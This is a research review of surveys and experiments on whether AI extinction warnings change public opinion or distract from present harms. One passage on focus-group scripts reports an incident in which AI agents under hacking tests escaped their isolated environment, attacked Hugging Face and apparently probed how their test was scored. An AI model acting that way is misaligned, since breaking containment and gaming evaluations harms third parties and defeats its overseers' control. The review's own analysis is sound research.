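People at the book event of 11 March 2026 were given far more than a short text. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and then took audience questions. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

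The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could jump 20 points if the middle answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Participants were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes their estimates hard to compare with those in other studies.

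People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, although two people are too few to establish a trend. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the better-informed had not simply started too high to move.

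The audience chose to attend the talk, and 93% of them already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence. People who choose to hear a speaker are probably more willing to believe him than people who would never go. But most of this audience already knew the arguments, and a less familiar crowd might have had more to learn. The effect on the general public could therefore be larger or smaller than 6 points.

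Forty audience members completed the first survey but not the second. If Soares had failed to convince most of them, the answers from people who completed both surveys overstate the shift.

### Why did the early tests find larger shifts?

Several differences could explain why the average estimate rose by 6.8 points in Georgiadis's study but by only 1.3 points in AI Impacts' main round. The most familiar is the lack of a control group. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 400 people estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction. Half of them, chosen at random, then watch a video about AI wiping out humanity, while the other half watch one about baking bread. Everyone then makes a second estimate.

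| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video | 14% | 21% | +7 |
| Bread video | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Effect of the warning | | | +3 |

The group in the first row rose by 7 points after the warning, but the bread viewers rose by 4 points without one. Perhaps the first question made them think seriously about AI for the first time, and they kept thinking about it during the video. Subtracting their change leaves an effect of 3 points for the warning. Georgiadis had no control group. Her media items raised estimates by about 6 points if a control group would have risen by 1, and by about 2 if it would have risen by 5.

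Careless answers mostly cancel out in an average, but they inflate any count of people whose worry increased, such as the one Georgiadis used. By her rule, AI Impacts' arguments would have succeeded with 20% of readers, and the 15% who became less worried would not have counted. Vasco Grilo objected to the rule for this reason in a comment on Otto's summary, and Otto replied that the full paper also compared averages.

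Demand effects may also have raised the early figures, if people gave higher estimates because they sensed that the researcher expected them. Comparison with a bread video would not fully correct for this, since its viewers get no such hint. The music argument is a better check because AI Impacts introduced it as an argument about a threat to humanity, so its readers got the same hint as readers of the real arguments.

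Neither problem explains the gap between the two studies, however. AI Impacts also asked the same people twice and told them they were about to read an argument about a threat to humanity. Its 1.3-point change is also raw, with nothing subtracted for the sham. If repeated questions or a wish to please the researcher were enough to raise estimates by 6 or 7 points, they should have done so in both studies.

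The material is a more likely explanation. Georgiadis's participants saw journalism and video, with examples and recognisable people, while AI Impacts' participants read a few numbered claims. In the two Observatory studies, longer articles tended to raise awareness more, although a Washington Post article raised it much less than a Salon article of similar length. Timing may also have mattered. Georgiadis ran her surveys within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few people had thought about the subject. By 2024 many of AI Impacts' participants would have heard some version of the warning. Their average estimate started at 24%, though the question made high answers easier to give because it included disempowerment and assumed that very advanced AI would exist.

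They would also have heard from people who thought the warning was nonsense. The first AI Impacts round suggests that opposing arguments can more than cancel a warning's effect, and Georgiadis's participants saw a single item with no reply to it. In the Harvard conversation, Kestin raised counterarguments throughout, but Soares was there to answer them, and the audience still became more worried. AI Impacts printed the objections without replies. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested testing whether this matters by following each counterargument with a response. Until someone does, objections seem to weaken a warning much more when they go unanswered.

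### Tests with a comparison group

Randomised studies give some evidence that warnings have a real effect. The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested had only a slight effect, but a headline is a very brief warning.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dose of warnings in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks", changes how people see it. They randomly assigned Americans to read packets of articles and surveyed them before and after. Four of the packets explained language models or recommendation systems in a neutral tone, with or without the human terms. A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, warned of catastrophic risks and major harms to society, and one passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading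 session could change opinions at all.

Views of AI shifted substantially among the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet, while the human terms made little or no difference. Each survey covered the loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. For the questions about control, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after, so participants couldn't repeat or adjust a remembered answer, as they could in the Observatory's surveys.

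The participants read more carefully than most people read a newspaper. They earned $16.50 each, spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and had to get at least seven of nine comprehension questions right for their responses to count. The packet covered severe harms to society as well as catastrophe, so the result shows that a long, alarming read can change people's views of AI, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the prospect of extinction.

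## Why do some people dismiss extinction warnings, and what makes them credible?

People who disagree with the 2023 statement on extinction most often say that other problems matter more. Fewer say outright that AI won't wipe out humanity. Researchers have proposed deeper psychological reasons for the resistance but have barely tested them on messages about AI. The best clue to what makes a warning credible comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026, where a real incident persuaded conservatives who had not been persuaded by warnings from AI executives.

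### What dissenters say

In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the Center for AI Safety's statement to 1,101 American adults from the Prolific panel and asked them to explain their reactions in their own words. The 342 who disagreed gave the reasons below, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. One comment could count towards more than one reason.

| Theme | Share of dissenters | Typical argument |
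|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war or climate change is more serious |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI may do harm, but it won't kill everyone |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak to be dangerous |
| Control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace AI, not fear it |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no feelings or consciousness |
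| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The 23.4% who rejected extinction amount to 80 people, or about 7% of everyone in the survey. These figures probably understate disbelief, because the coders counted only explicit rejections. A comment that AI was nothing to worry about, for example, would not have counted.

The statement's wording probably led more people to raise the most common objection, that other priorities matter more. Many dissenters objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse may still want governments to act on AI, so Rethink Priorities could not tell whether the comparison made people less worried or only less willing to agree with the statement. Other dissenters brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Dissenters below the median age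 of 30 raised other priorities more often (43.3%) than older ones did (27.8%). The analysts had not planned this age comparison and recommend checking it in a larger sample.

In many of the "not yet" comments, people gave the weakness of current AI as reason enough not to worry. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. These arguments depend on people having time to respond once AI does become dangerous. Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners explain why preparations have to start early, which they can do without claiming that the danger is close.

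Most of those who expected humans to stay in control thought that control was built into the technology. One asked why nobody could simply switch off the computer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, describes a similar divide between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Rethink Priorities regards many of the public's comments about control as misunderstandings. If that is right, information should help correct them, which would fit the larger shifts among newcomers at the Harvard book talk.

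The reasons people write down may also not be why they dismiss the warnings. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by AI silly might write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more respectable. Others might have several reasons and stay just as opposed after one is answered. A researcher could test this by giving a random half of dissenters a reply to their objection and checking whether more of them change their minds than in the other half.

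### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three explanations that people would be unlikely to give in a survey. They argue that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction warnings. All three explanations are inferences about how people respond to AI warnings, because they are based on research about other subjects, such as cancer care, advertising and memory.

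The claim about death draws on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people manage by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, American students write about either their own death or watching television, then judge two essay writers, one who praises the United States and one who criticises it. In early studies, those who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly.

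That result has not replicated well. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 1,500 participants and found no such effect, even in laboratories that had taken advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory disputed the project's data analysis, so the question remains open, but the effect is too uncertain to be strong evidence in an argument about AI.

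Even a reliable effect on patriotism would be weak evidence about whether people believe a warning. The failed replication also doesn't rule out that people avoid reading about their own extinction, since they might skip an unpleasant article without becoming more patriotic. Experiments that pay people to read a text can't detect this avoidance.

There are better reasons to doubt that people dismiss extinction warnings mainly because they mention death. When dissenters in the 2023 survey named more urgent problems, they chose nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, all of which can kill many people. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the successes in mobilising the public. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If that is why the film succeeded, familiarity matters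 more than whether a message mentions death, and people might engage with an extinction warning that seemed less remote.

The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times and reached 512. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first four months, and expects the same increase every four months, will predict 10. Wagenaar and Sagaria documented this kind of error in 1975, and later work found it even among highly educated people who knew about the bias.

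Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic. That is plausible and would explain some of the "not yet" comments. But those comments could equally come from people who doubt that AI will keep improving at all, and that doubt, even if mistaken, isn't an error of arithmetic. The bias also matters less for warnings that don't depend on rapid growth. An experimenter could test the explanation by teaching some readers how doubling works before they see a warning, then checking whether the warning affects them more than it affects other readers.

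The third explanation relies on the self-reference effect, a well-established finding about memory. People remember a word such as "stubborn" better if they have considered whether it describes them than if they have considered only its meaning or sound. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding to whether people engage with a message at all, which is a different outcome because a person may clearly remember a warning and still think it absurd.

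The paper offers some evidence about AI. Internet searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. The paper argues that any parent can imagine losing a child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But the story also had a named victim, a lawsuit and heavy news coverage, and search data can't separate their effects from that of personal relevance. Extinction messages also ranked low in the paper's own MaxDiff test, which is consistent with its explanation, but the test did not measure why people ranked the messages as they did.

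Later findings have weakened the claim that much of the public can't engage with the subject. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. By the following summer, noticeably more Americans were naming AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction. These people may not campaign about the danger, but they must have taken in the idea to name it.

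### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In its first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this appeal to authority fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The firm concluded that its case for catastrophic risk had come across as conjecture.

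For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the executives with an account of a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had broken out of their isolated environment and carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

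METR published those details on 26 August, after the last group had met, so participants heard a simpler version. Most had not known about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

One possible reason is that the incident answers several of the dissenters' objections from 2023. The attack has already happened, which counters the claim that AI isn't dangerous yet. The AI agents also did something their developer had tried to prevent, and they did harm without a body or any sign of consciousness. The incident's effect fits less well with the idea that people need a personal connection to a danger, since few participants can have experienced an attack by AI agents on a company. A concrete example may be enough, even when it is remote from the listener's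 own life.

The participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* series and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such associations make an AI takeover seem like a matter for superhero films, and a few of the 2023 dissenters dismissed the danger as science fiction. In the August groups, the comparisons came up alongside a true story and don't seem to have undermined it. The new script also included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have weakened the objection before anyone made it.

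Other changes to the script may have helped too. Engagious had replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with the better-received claim that AI is dehumanising. People who agree with the first part of a script may be more receptive to the rest. A researcher could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to scripts that include the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither, but are otherwise identical.

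It is also unclear how far the participants' beliefs moved. An attack on a company's computers makes it easier to believe that AI can escape human control, but much more would have to happen for AI to cause extinction. The script's section on future problems covered people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, people using it to gain power over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself. A participant could have found the whole section more plausible while still doubting that AI would kill everyone.

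Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is. Suppose 9 of 12 conservative men found the incident persuasive. Even if the firm had picked them at random from all conservative men, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. Participants also hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

Small groups can reveal problems that researchers had not thought of. Engagious expected to build credibility by starting with current harms such as job losses, and did not foresee that it would need a real example of an AI system causing harm. Because the firm wasn't looking for this result, it is somewhat less likely to have read it into the participants' reactions. It also learned that conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but distrusted "more regulation" as an idea, while some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that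 the government would enforce them badly. Large surveys can then test how widespread such reactions are.

### Does the messenger matter?

The conservatives may have distrusted these particular executives, or they may have wanted evidence rather than anyone's opinion. The dial tests can't show which, because the script changed both at once. The expert-opinion argument performed weakly in the AI Impacts poll, which hints that the problem may go beyond executives.

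People have reason to be suspicious of AI companies, and many are. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% of people believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted, while one in five people trusted nobody.

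The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans' views of AI scientists are less political than their views of climate scientists or scientists in general, but more negative, partly because of unease about unintended consequences. That unease could make warnings more credible, since people who think AI research is reckless may readily believe a researcher who calls it dangerous.

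Scientists also differ over what to worry about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and suggests that most did not name an existential threat. A researcher who worries most about misinformation may still consider extinction possible. But people who hear that "scientists warn of extinction" can easily find scientists who emphasise other risks.

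Surveys of trust can't show who changes people's minds. An executive who says his own product could kill everyone might be more convincing than a professor, because he seems to be speaking against his own interests. Or listeners might suspect him of advertising how powerful the product is. Only an experiment that attributes the same message to different people can show which reaction is more common.

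The most informative experiment of this kind concerns AI's effect on the environment, not extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive message, a negative message or none, and attributed each message to a scientist or a news outlet. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, the negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The positive message raised them by about 20 points from either source. Switching between the positive and negative messages therefore changed ratings by about 50 points, compared with about 2 for switching the source.

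The source had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges (p = 0.036). With that many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of home heating choices in which the content of a message mattered but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

These results may not carry over to extinction warnings. In the environmental experiment, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific backing. The contrast between a scientist and the head of an AI company is much sharper, because the executive has a financial stake. People can also imagine measuring electricity use. Readers who cannot check a claim about human extinction may rely more on who is making it.

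Other experiments have varied the source of messages about AI risks, but they do not settle the matter for extinction:

- Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomised both the content and the source of messages to Americans about racial bias, automation and language models.
- Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between them.
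- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, three of them warnings by well-known figures such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each author made a different argument, so a difference in readers' reactions could come from either the author or the argument.

The same problem affects the comparison between news outlets in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, where each outlet supplied its own material.

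No published experiment appears to have tested the same extinction warning from a scientist, an executive, a politician and a former employee of an AI company. Former employees would be especially useful to include because they have inside knowledge but may no longer have a reason to promote the company. Such an experiment would have to be large to test whether conservatives and liberals respond to different messengers, as the dial tests suggest. Detecting a difference between the two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

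## Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

A warning that people find credible could still do damage if it made them care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments suggest that reading about extinction has little effect of this kind on the public. In one of the three, people who read about extinction took present harms slightly less seriously, but the next experiment did not replicate this result. Researchers know much less about journalists, donors and lawmakers, who matter more to most versions of the critics' argument.

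### What the critics claim

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list harms that they say AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They accuse AI companies of using poor research to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and urge the public and regulators not to fall for it.

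The editors of *Nature* made a similar case in a June 2023 editorial, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They compared extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, Price's 2024 reply to the editorial). They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

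Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' reasoning in steps. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer that discussion towards future risks.
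4. Political leaders write laws for AI that may exist one day.

According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from the harms of today's AI if all four steps happen. None of the steps requires ordinary people to worry less about those harms.

Other critics are concerned about the public's attention. Jecker (2024) argues that headline-grabbing talk of existential risk diverts attention from immediate problems, such as how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about the paper, also blames reporters who invite predictions of disaster. The argument continued after the 2023 debate. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,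 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The distraction hypothesis therefore contains two claims. The first is that individuals worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. The second is that institutions give present harms less attention, with newspapers giving them less space, donors less money and legislatures less time. Either could be true without the other. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends six on the danger of losing control, it has only four left for biased hiring software and everything else, even if voters are as worried about that software as before. Alternatively, voters might lose interest in biased software while the committee keeps to a timetable it drew up a year ago.

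### Three experiments on the public

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and the short texts beneath them in the style of the New York Times, so each group read about a different subject in much the same voice.

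Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. Some concerned existential risks, some present harms and some benefits. Over the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked about them in three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

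Study 1 asked only about capability. Study 2 split that question into likelihood and impact, and Study 3 used all three measures, to see whether people distinguished between them.

Asking about likelihood and impact separately is important for testing the distraction hypothesis. Someone who has just read about human extinction may not change their estimate of how common biased hiring software is, but may now find it trivial by comparison. Only the question about impact would detect that change.

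The table shows how the extinction headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the coefficients would be negative.

| Measure | Study | Scale | Coefficient | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
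| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, and the result remained clearly significant after adjustment for multiple tests. This effect was more than half as large as the same headlines' effect on AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm, which was 0.28 points on the same scale. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes AI in general seem more dangerous. That would fit the position stated in the title of a commentary on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. But the effect on present harms was smaller in Study 3 and was not significant after the adjustment.

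The exception is the impact measure in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than people who had read nothing. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as a trend towards lower perceived impact.

Missing the threshold by 0.001 is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Adjusting p-values is a sensible precaution for someone who claims to have found an effect, but Hoes and Gilardi mainly claim that there is no effect. A stricter test makes that conclusion easier to reach, because more of the evidence for a distraction is then attributed to chance.

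### How large a distraction could Study 3 have missed?

Study 3 repeated the impact question and found a small rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45). Readers can use the published figures to calculate an approximate confidence interval, which shows how large a fall the study could have missed.

The calculation needs the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study.

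1. A two-sided p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero.
2. The estimate is 0.11, so one standard error is 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and 1.96 × 0.146 is about 0.286.
4. The interval therefore runs from 0.11 − 0.286 to 0.11 + 0.286, or from about −0.18 to 0.40.

The results of Study 3 are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale. The average would fall by that much if 18 in every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about −0.18 for the likelihood measure and about −0.11 for capability on the ten-point scale. These results are compatible with a small distraction effect, but not a large one, among American readers who have just seen five headlines.

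The estimate from Study 2, −0.42, lies well outside the interval from Study 3. Its p-value implies a standard error of at most 0.15, so if both studies measured the same effect, a gap this wide would occur by chance at most about 1 time in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because this pair of results was chosen as the most discordant in the table. Still, the gap may reflect a real difference between the studies.

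Two differences between the studies may explain their different results. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were, so we can't tell from Study 3 whether the fall came mainly from British readers. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement from each category, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Rating several present harms in a row may lead people to think about them more carefully and rely less on a comparison with extinction.

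Without a reason to prefer either study, a cautious reader might average the two estimates, which gives a fall of about 0.15 points, less than 2% of the scale's range. The paper's title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, is more definite than either this result or the paper's text, which reports no consistent evidence of a distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

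The impact question may also be a poor measure of how much people think is at stake. In Study 3, participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about as highly as that of present harms, yet few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than misinformation. Some participants may have given lower ratings to outcomes they thought would never happen, even though the question told them to assume they would. If so, a change in the rated impact of present harms could also partly reflect a change in how likely people thought those harms were.

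Participants rated present harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. A factor analysis, which checks which answers tend to rise and fall together, showed that people treated the two kinds of risk as distinct.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. These included support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign it, and support for policies to govern AI. These three outcomes are closer to politics than ratings of risk are, but the article's main text gives no results for them. The article's conclusion about distraction applies to the risk ratings.

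### What one set of headlines can't test

Critics can reply that they object to years of coverage, not five headlines, and that effects too small for an experiment to detect might accumulate. If each week's news about extinction lowered a reader's concern about present harms by 0.02 points, a study of this size would not detect the weekly effect, but the total after two years would be about 2 points. The effects would add up this way only if each one lasted and the week's news about deepfakes or layoffs did not reverse it.

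Participants' earlier exposure to extinction warnings could also hide a distraction effect, as it can hide a warning's other effects. By February 2024 they had lived through almost a year of prominent warnings, which might already have distracted them as much as such warnings could.

Polls offer some evidence on whether longer exposure to extinction warnings crowds out other concerns. In October 2026, after more than three years of coverage of these warnings, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of widespread job losses from AI as saw a high risk of extinction. The warnings have clearly not come to dominate the public's view of AI. But the polls lack a control group, and perhaps even more people would have worried about jobs if nobody had mentioned extinction.

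The comparison with the control group, which saw no headlines, also misses one way that talk of extinction could distract people. Newspapers have limited space, so an article about extinction may replace one about present harms. For example, readers might rate their concern about biased hiring software at 7.0 after seeing no headlines, 7.0 after headlines about extinction and 7.4 after headlines about present harms. Compared with the control group, the extinction headlines would have had no effect. But if an editor printed them instead of the headlines about present harms, readers would be 0.4 points less concerned. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read about present harms, so their data allow this comparison, but the results they report on distraction don't include it.

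The ratings also don't measure attention directly. A person may think misinformation is as likely and as serious as ever, yet spend the evening reading about rogue AI. Researchers could test for this by offering people a choice of articles after the headlines and recording which they open, or by giving them money to divide between charities that work on different AI problems. Extinction may draw less attention away from other problems in such tests than critics fear, since it ranked last when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages.

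### Journalists, donors and lawmakers

Experiments on the public can't show whether institutions have turned away from present harms. For that, researchers have to examine what institutions did and work out what they would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. The second step is much harder. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, so attention to extinction and attention to present harms could both have grown even if one was slowing the other's growth.

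Swoboda and colleagues use the same point against the critics. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. The reasoning still leaves the matter open, because finding no evidence that warnings attracted investment doesn't show that they didn't.

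#### News coverage

News coverage shows little sign that extinction has displaced other subjects. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects that each article described, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Existential risks were the fifth most common of six categories, after risks to society, risks to legal and other rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks, in that order. Only environmental risks were less common.

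Counting articles is a limited test of distraction. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a short item about a chatbot's mistake. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent some major newspapers. They also report the whole period together, which hides any change after the extinction statement of May 2023. A better test would check whether, in months with unusually heavy coverage of extinction, the number of articles about bias or surveillance fell below what the overall growth in AI news would predict.

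*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that, within one category of risk, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. Yet misinformation featured in a similar share of articles about AI risks in right-leaning outlets (20.8%) and left-leaning ones (21.6%). This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of outlets differ in many other ways and misinformation is only one of the present harms.

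#### Public attention to the critics' causes

Google searches are a rough measure of what people wanted to know about. After extinction warnings became prominent in the spring of 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, while searches for autonomous weapons were lower.

General interest in AI could explain the increases. After accounting for that interest, searches for 10 of 14 topics, which included present harms and the people and organisations that work on them, showed no clear link with searches for existential risk from AI. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, tended to be higher when searches for existential risk were higher. Searches for copyright and "AI ethics" tended to be lower, though the link with "AI ethics" was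 very weak. The copyright result is hard to interpret because most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI.

These are only correlations. A news event that led people to look up both Bender and extinction would produce a positive correlation even if neither subject drew attention to the other. Still, warnings could plausibly have helped some of the critics become better known, since a reporter who covers a dramatic warning often looks for someone who disagrees with it. On Twitter (now X), several prominent critics gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. But more followers for Bender may not mean more attention to wage theft or wrongful arrests if people follow her for her views on extinction.

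#### Money

Organisations that work on present harms continued to receive grants. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The first grant averaged about $114,000 a year and the second about $443,000. Ford also gave Hanna's own institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies together promised more than $200 million for efforts focused on current harms, without saying when they would spend it.

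Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The organisations might also have received more if donors had heard nothing about extinction. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a gradual shift.

Work on extinction risk has received much more money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper that disputes one of the main arguments for that risk, says that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for such work, three times what the ten philanthropies promised. This shows that talk of extinction can attract money, but it diverts money from work on present harms only if donors would otherwise have funded that work. Someone who gives because they fear human extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research or kept the money.

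#### Laws and summits

The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 is the best example of extinction taking up space on a political agenda. Three of its four round-table discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down problems such as bias and misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but if they don't, the summit's choice of subjects looks more like the distraction that critics describe.

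Evidence from the United States in the same year points the other way. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of existential harm diverts legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one, so the bills are better evidence of what politicians wanted to be seen doing than of how they spent their time.

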